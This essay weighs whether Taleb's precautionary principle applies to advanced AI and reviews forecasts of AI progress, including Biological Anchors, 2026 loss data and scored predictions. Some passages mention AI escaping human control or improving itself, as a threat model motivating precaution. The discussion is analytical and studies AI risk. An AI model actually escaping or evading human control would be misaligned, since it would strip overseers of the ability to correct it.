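Ruin is a loss from which no recovery is possible, such as a gambler losing his last dollar or a species going extinct. Taleb and colleagues argue in their 2014 paper that small risks of ruin are unacceptable because people take them again and again. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of being ruined (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and that chance approaches certainty as the exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

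A transition to advanced AI may be a risk that humanity takes only once. A timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates background risk, which accumulates each year, from the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. A 1 in 10,000 risk taken once stays at 1 in 10,000 because it doesn't accumulate.

Taleb's general answer to this sort of point is that people should consider the risk of the whole activity, not of a single episode. One cigarette does very little harm, but hardly anyone smokes only one. If AI companies release 200 ever more powerful systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin, the total chance is about 18 percent. But the argument works only if the risk per system doesn't fall too fast. If the first system carries a 1 percent risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2 percent however many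 systems follow. Whether AI resembles smoking depends on whether developers learn to make it safer faster than it becomes more dangerous, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of ruin.

The 2014 paper makes the stronger argument that a record without disasters doesn't prove an activity safe, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game safe. If the risk per release were 1 in 10,000, a hundred releases would pass without disaster 99 percent of the time. It would take about 30,000 harmless releases to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below that level.

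### Does AI meet the conditions for precaution?

Taleb and his co-authors apply their version of the precautionary principle only when harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible, and when the tails are fat. In those cases, if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to everyone, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. *The Precautionary Principle* contrasts small-scale nuclear power, where an accident does local damage and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works, with genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. Other warning signs are interconnected parts and a top-down design that hasn't gone through long trial and error.

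Many of the harms people attribute to AI fail this test. A chatbot's bad medical advice can kill someone, but the harm is local. Human extinction or a permanent loss of human control would pass, since both are irreversible. Software also spreads easily across connected networks, and advanced AI has no long record of harmless variation like the one the paper credits to nature. If AI could escape human control, it would seem to meet the conditions at least as well as modified crops do. But the conditions only describe the kind of harm that calls for precaution. They don't specify how much evidence makes a suspected risk, such as AI escaping control, worth acting on. They also concern only ruin, so the principle would not call for precaution against AI that multiplied economic growth without doing lasting harm, even though such AI would be transformative.

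Taleb has declined to apply the principle to AI. When Walker pressed him in an interview, apparently from 2024, he said that people can shut down a computer and that robots couldn't yet climb stairs. Walker suggested that AI might automate AI research and then improve itself, and Taleb replied, "Let's see if it can do that." He added that constraints could come afterward and that nobody can constrain research ahead of time. His more recent warning about AI, in Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, concerns a fragile stock market rally.

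His answer to Walker is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, which argues that in ruin problems the evidence arrives too late. He does oppose releasing modified crops into nature but not studying them. That distinction helps less with AI, because if the dangerous step is AI improving itself, it could happen during the research. One of his co-authors, Read, is more worried, though for different reasons. In *What is to be done?*, Read doubts that anyone will create a genuine superintelligence but expects AI to make other disasters more likely, including accidental nuclear war and dangerous synthetic biology.

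### The dispute with Tetlock

Taleb's criticism of binary forecasts was aimed largely at Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that they never meant the tournaments to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence community wanted better answers to questions it could check soon, so the organizers chose events that experts thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening.

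Tetlock and his co-authors mainly counter that nobody can do without probabilities. Taleb and his colleagues accept that some claims of systemic risk are frivolous, and rejecting those claims means judging them too improbable to act on. Without such judgments, anyone with a worst-case story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and his co-authors want people to state these probabilities explicitly and try to improve them.

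They illustrate the trade-off with hypothetical curves based loosely on tournament data. To catch 84 percent of real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 50 percent of cases when there is no threat, and ordinary forecasters in 67 percent. To catch 99 percent, the false alarm rates rise to 90 and 96 percent, so skill prevents far fewer false alarms. This favors Taleb somewhat, because a society that can't risk missing any threat will act on most alarms, whoever raises them.

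Tetlock and his co-authors also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods for improving forecasts to lose nearly all their power as events become rarer. Nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping, and it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events. A superforecaster's record on elections and border clashes is therefore limited evidence of their skill on a question like human extinction.

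Taleb and colleagues replied in 2023 that skill at predicting P_K "provides no information" about G_K. A small error in the probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the event. They asked whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15 to 17 percent. Tetlock's side also asked for the returns on Taleb's trading strategy, and Taleb's side asked why good forecasters aren't rich.

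"No information" is too strong, even by Taleb's own formula. If the spread of possible death tolls stays the same, raising the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent (an example Tetlock and his co-authors use) raises the expected deaths tenfold. Taleb is right that the probability and the expected loss can also move in opposite directions. If P_K halves while α drops from 3 to 1.1, the expected loss beyond K rises to about 3.7 times its earlier value. A decision maker needs both numbers, and neither side has a proven way of estimating the expected loss for transformative AI.

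### Infinite costs and lost benefits

The 2014 paper treats the harm from ruin as infinite in an attempt to avoid the need for probabilities. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

But if ruin counts as an infinite loss, a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction is exactly as bad as a 50 percent chance, which gives no way to decide which danger to deal with first. The argument also fails when inaction carries a risk of ruin. If advanced AI might prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, then developing it and not developing it both have an infinite expected loss, and the two can't be compared. Taleb and his co-authors avoid some of these problems by treating certain risks as "practically of probability zero". That is sensible, but it is also a judgment about probability, as Tetlock's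 side said.

A weaker principle still holds. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle works with finite losses. Spending 1 unit on a precaution that fully prevents a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile on average when the chance of the loss is above 1 in 1,000. For a loss of a million, the cutoff is 1 in a million.

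Applying the principle still requires at least a rough probability. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI because scientists generally agree that the risk is not zero, though they disagree on its size. Plenty of far-fetched dangers would also meet that standard. The same problem arises in the debate over whether AI systems could suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that a precautionary rule needs a probability threshold, and that under deep uncertainty nobody can confidently place a system above or below it.

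Precaution also has to count what people would give up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared the AI race to Russian roulette, as reported by Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Bostrom prefers the comparison of risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence held their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

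(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, waiting is often the best choice in his model, usually for less than ten years. He also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would be a far greater loss if he included future generations. In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

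Even so, Bostrom's objection seriously weakens any attempt to settle AI policy by pointing to the worst case, because the best case is extreme too. But it doesn't support a bet on the status quo. The patient in his analogy faces a decision only if the surgery is possible, and then either having it or refusing it could be a very serious mistake.

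## What do compute trends and past forecasts show about the pace of change?

Someone must be able to build advanced AI before anyone has to decide whether to launch it. Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, uses the cost of computation to estimate when building it will become possible.

### How Biological Anchors works

The method starts with the computation needed to train transformative AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of the method on Astral Codex Ten.

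Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra started from several quantities in biology, which she called anchors. Her main anchor is the computing power of the human brain. If AI needs about that much to run, the computation needed to train it depends on how far ahead it must learn to plan, because practicing a task that lasts for months uses far more computation than practicing one that lasts for seconds. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for different planning horizons. A much higher anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

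Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. Chips get cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying these three trends gives the growth of "effective compute". In her model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer can afford the computation it needs by then. She estimated a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

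Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the whole approach was unsound. He argued that brains and evolution may use computation so differently from AI that biological anchors are a poor guide to how much AI needs. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. He thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner.

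Karnofsky replied that the anchors work better as rough limits than as exact targets. If evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, researchers with that much should probably manage it too. This argument is reasonable, but an upper limit doesn't give a median date. Cotra's median of 2052 depends on the weights she gave the anchors below the limit, and those weights were mostly guesswork.

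### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

So far, Cotra's trend estimates have been a larger source of error than her anchors. Alexander finds that AI improved mainly through more computation, as she assumed, and that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200 percent a year, which means efficiency tripled annually. Alexander takes these numbers from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

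Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where many easy gains remain, than on easy ones like this image recognition task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

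The error compounds. Epoch's data show effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected about 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the distance the model has to cover at about twelve factors of ten. At a constant rate, that takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Correcting only the figure for algorithms brings it down to 13. (Cotra's median is later than 2042 because growth in her model doesn't stay constant.) When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

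However, this doesn't prove that 2052 was wrong. Nobody has built transformative AI, so the evidence can test the forecast's growth rates but not its estimate of the computation required. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, underestimating that amount by a factor of a million would delay the date by only about six years. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether growth continues than on how much computation is required.

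Epoch estimates that the computation used in training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, not counting better algorithms. Ten years of that would multiply the computation in a training run by more than 360,000. Cheaper chips can supply only part of the increase, and spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that a collapse in AI investment would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would carry on. A reader replies that without investment in chip factories, the computing power added each year would stay roughly constant. This matters because the forecast relies on exponential growth. If computation per training run stopped growing but algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, each further tenfold gain in effective computation would take about two years instead of one.

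The tripling is also uncertain. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 88 percent a year. That is almost three times Cotra's rate and less than half of Epoch's. Results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones, however.

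Another reader suspects that social pressure shaped the 2052 date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if a better estimate of algorithmic progress had made the result sound absurd. Alexander doubts it, because Cotra used the only suitable study available and got most of the rest right. The reader points out that Cotra later moved her median to about 2040 without relying on that estimate, so she had room to choose. Nobody can settle this, but if the reader is right, Cotra was under pressure to sound normal, and "nothing ever happens" encourages the same bias.

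### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seem to show another acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the logarithmic score from the volcano example, averaged over the model's predictions of what comes next in a text, so lower is better.

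*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. It fits two straight lines to the results, in which loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated research at once. The slow period does look unusual. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though later stages of training made the models much more capable. Averaged over the whole period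 since 2022, the two fitted lines imply a fall of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, only about twice the slow rate. If gw is right, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but nine months of data is too little to show whether it will.

Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader capability indexes show no break in 2026, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap between loss and these indexes to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

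The evidence is better for an earlier acceleration, in 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it in three of four measures. The exception is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. These doublings don't compound, because they happened at different companies, so the leading edge of the industry is moving about twice as fast as before.

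Even a twofold difference in doubling time matters a great deal over several years. In early 2026, Alexander estimated that AI could match people on tasks that take a person about six hours, and that this length was doubling every five months. After five more years at that pace, it would be about 12 working years. If it doubled every ten months instead, it would be less than ten working weeks.

Alexander told a doubtful reader that if progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it, or faster, there is a 66 percent chance of AGI within five to ten years. But giving the three cases equal chances is arbitrary. The trend is good evidence that AI won't stop improving soon, but much weaker evidence for when AGI will arrive.

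### How well forecasters did

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

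The same tournament also provides some of the best evidence for "nothing ever happens". Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. For example, they overestimated progress in green technology: superforecasters' median forecast for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tons, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. But individuals also failed to beat a rule that extended current trends. There was weak evidence that the median of everyone's forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, where both rules do well.

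The four AI questions are too few and too closely related to show that superforecasters always underrate AI. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use the results to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

People who follow AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts:

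| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
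| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

A forecaster who predicted no change would have done worse than the median forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but better on public concern. This suggests a narrower use for the "nothing ever happens" rule, since AI's capabilities and sales changed quickly while public opinion hardly moved. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of good benchmark forecasts is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

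Over the next year or so, forecasts fell further behind. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July.

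The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of the questions depend on the same underlying progress, so the misses are weaker evidence than dozens of independent failures would be. He also reports that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about progress, and that events have moved only 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

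### Why capability may change the world slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect that last result. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two computer scientists argue that once a capable system exists, companies still have to build useful products around it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, for example, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around electric motors. Regulation and the need for safety slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue mainly against sudden change, and their view is compatible with AI transforming the economy over several decades.

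The AI Futures Project answers that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. A doctor or lawyer can use a chatbot today without waiting for an employer to redesign anything. AI companies can also use their own systems for research before the rest of the economy adopts them. If this speeds up AI progress, slow adoption elsewhere may not delay the most important effects.

The sales figures support the rebuttal on speed. Epoch estimates that the leading companies' revenue rate grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even a group of AI enthusiasts expected. But AI can be widely used and still help with only a small share of work. Todd reports that it assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected.

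Programming is a useful test because programmers took up AI early. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Some of the extra code may be of little use. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

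These results favor Narayanan and Kapoor, though not quite for the reason they emphasize. The programmers had already adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. The delay came later, between writing code and releasing something people want. The AI Futures Project can therefore be right about how fast people adopt AI and still expect its effects too soon.

On the other hand, 30 percent more releases is a large change for a whole industry, and the study doesn't measure whether AI speeds up research inside AI companies. Faster coding will help researchers there less than it seems if they face similar delays in testing ideas and choosing which to pursue. But if AI can take over that work too, a study of ordinary software firms will underestimate the speedup.
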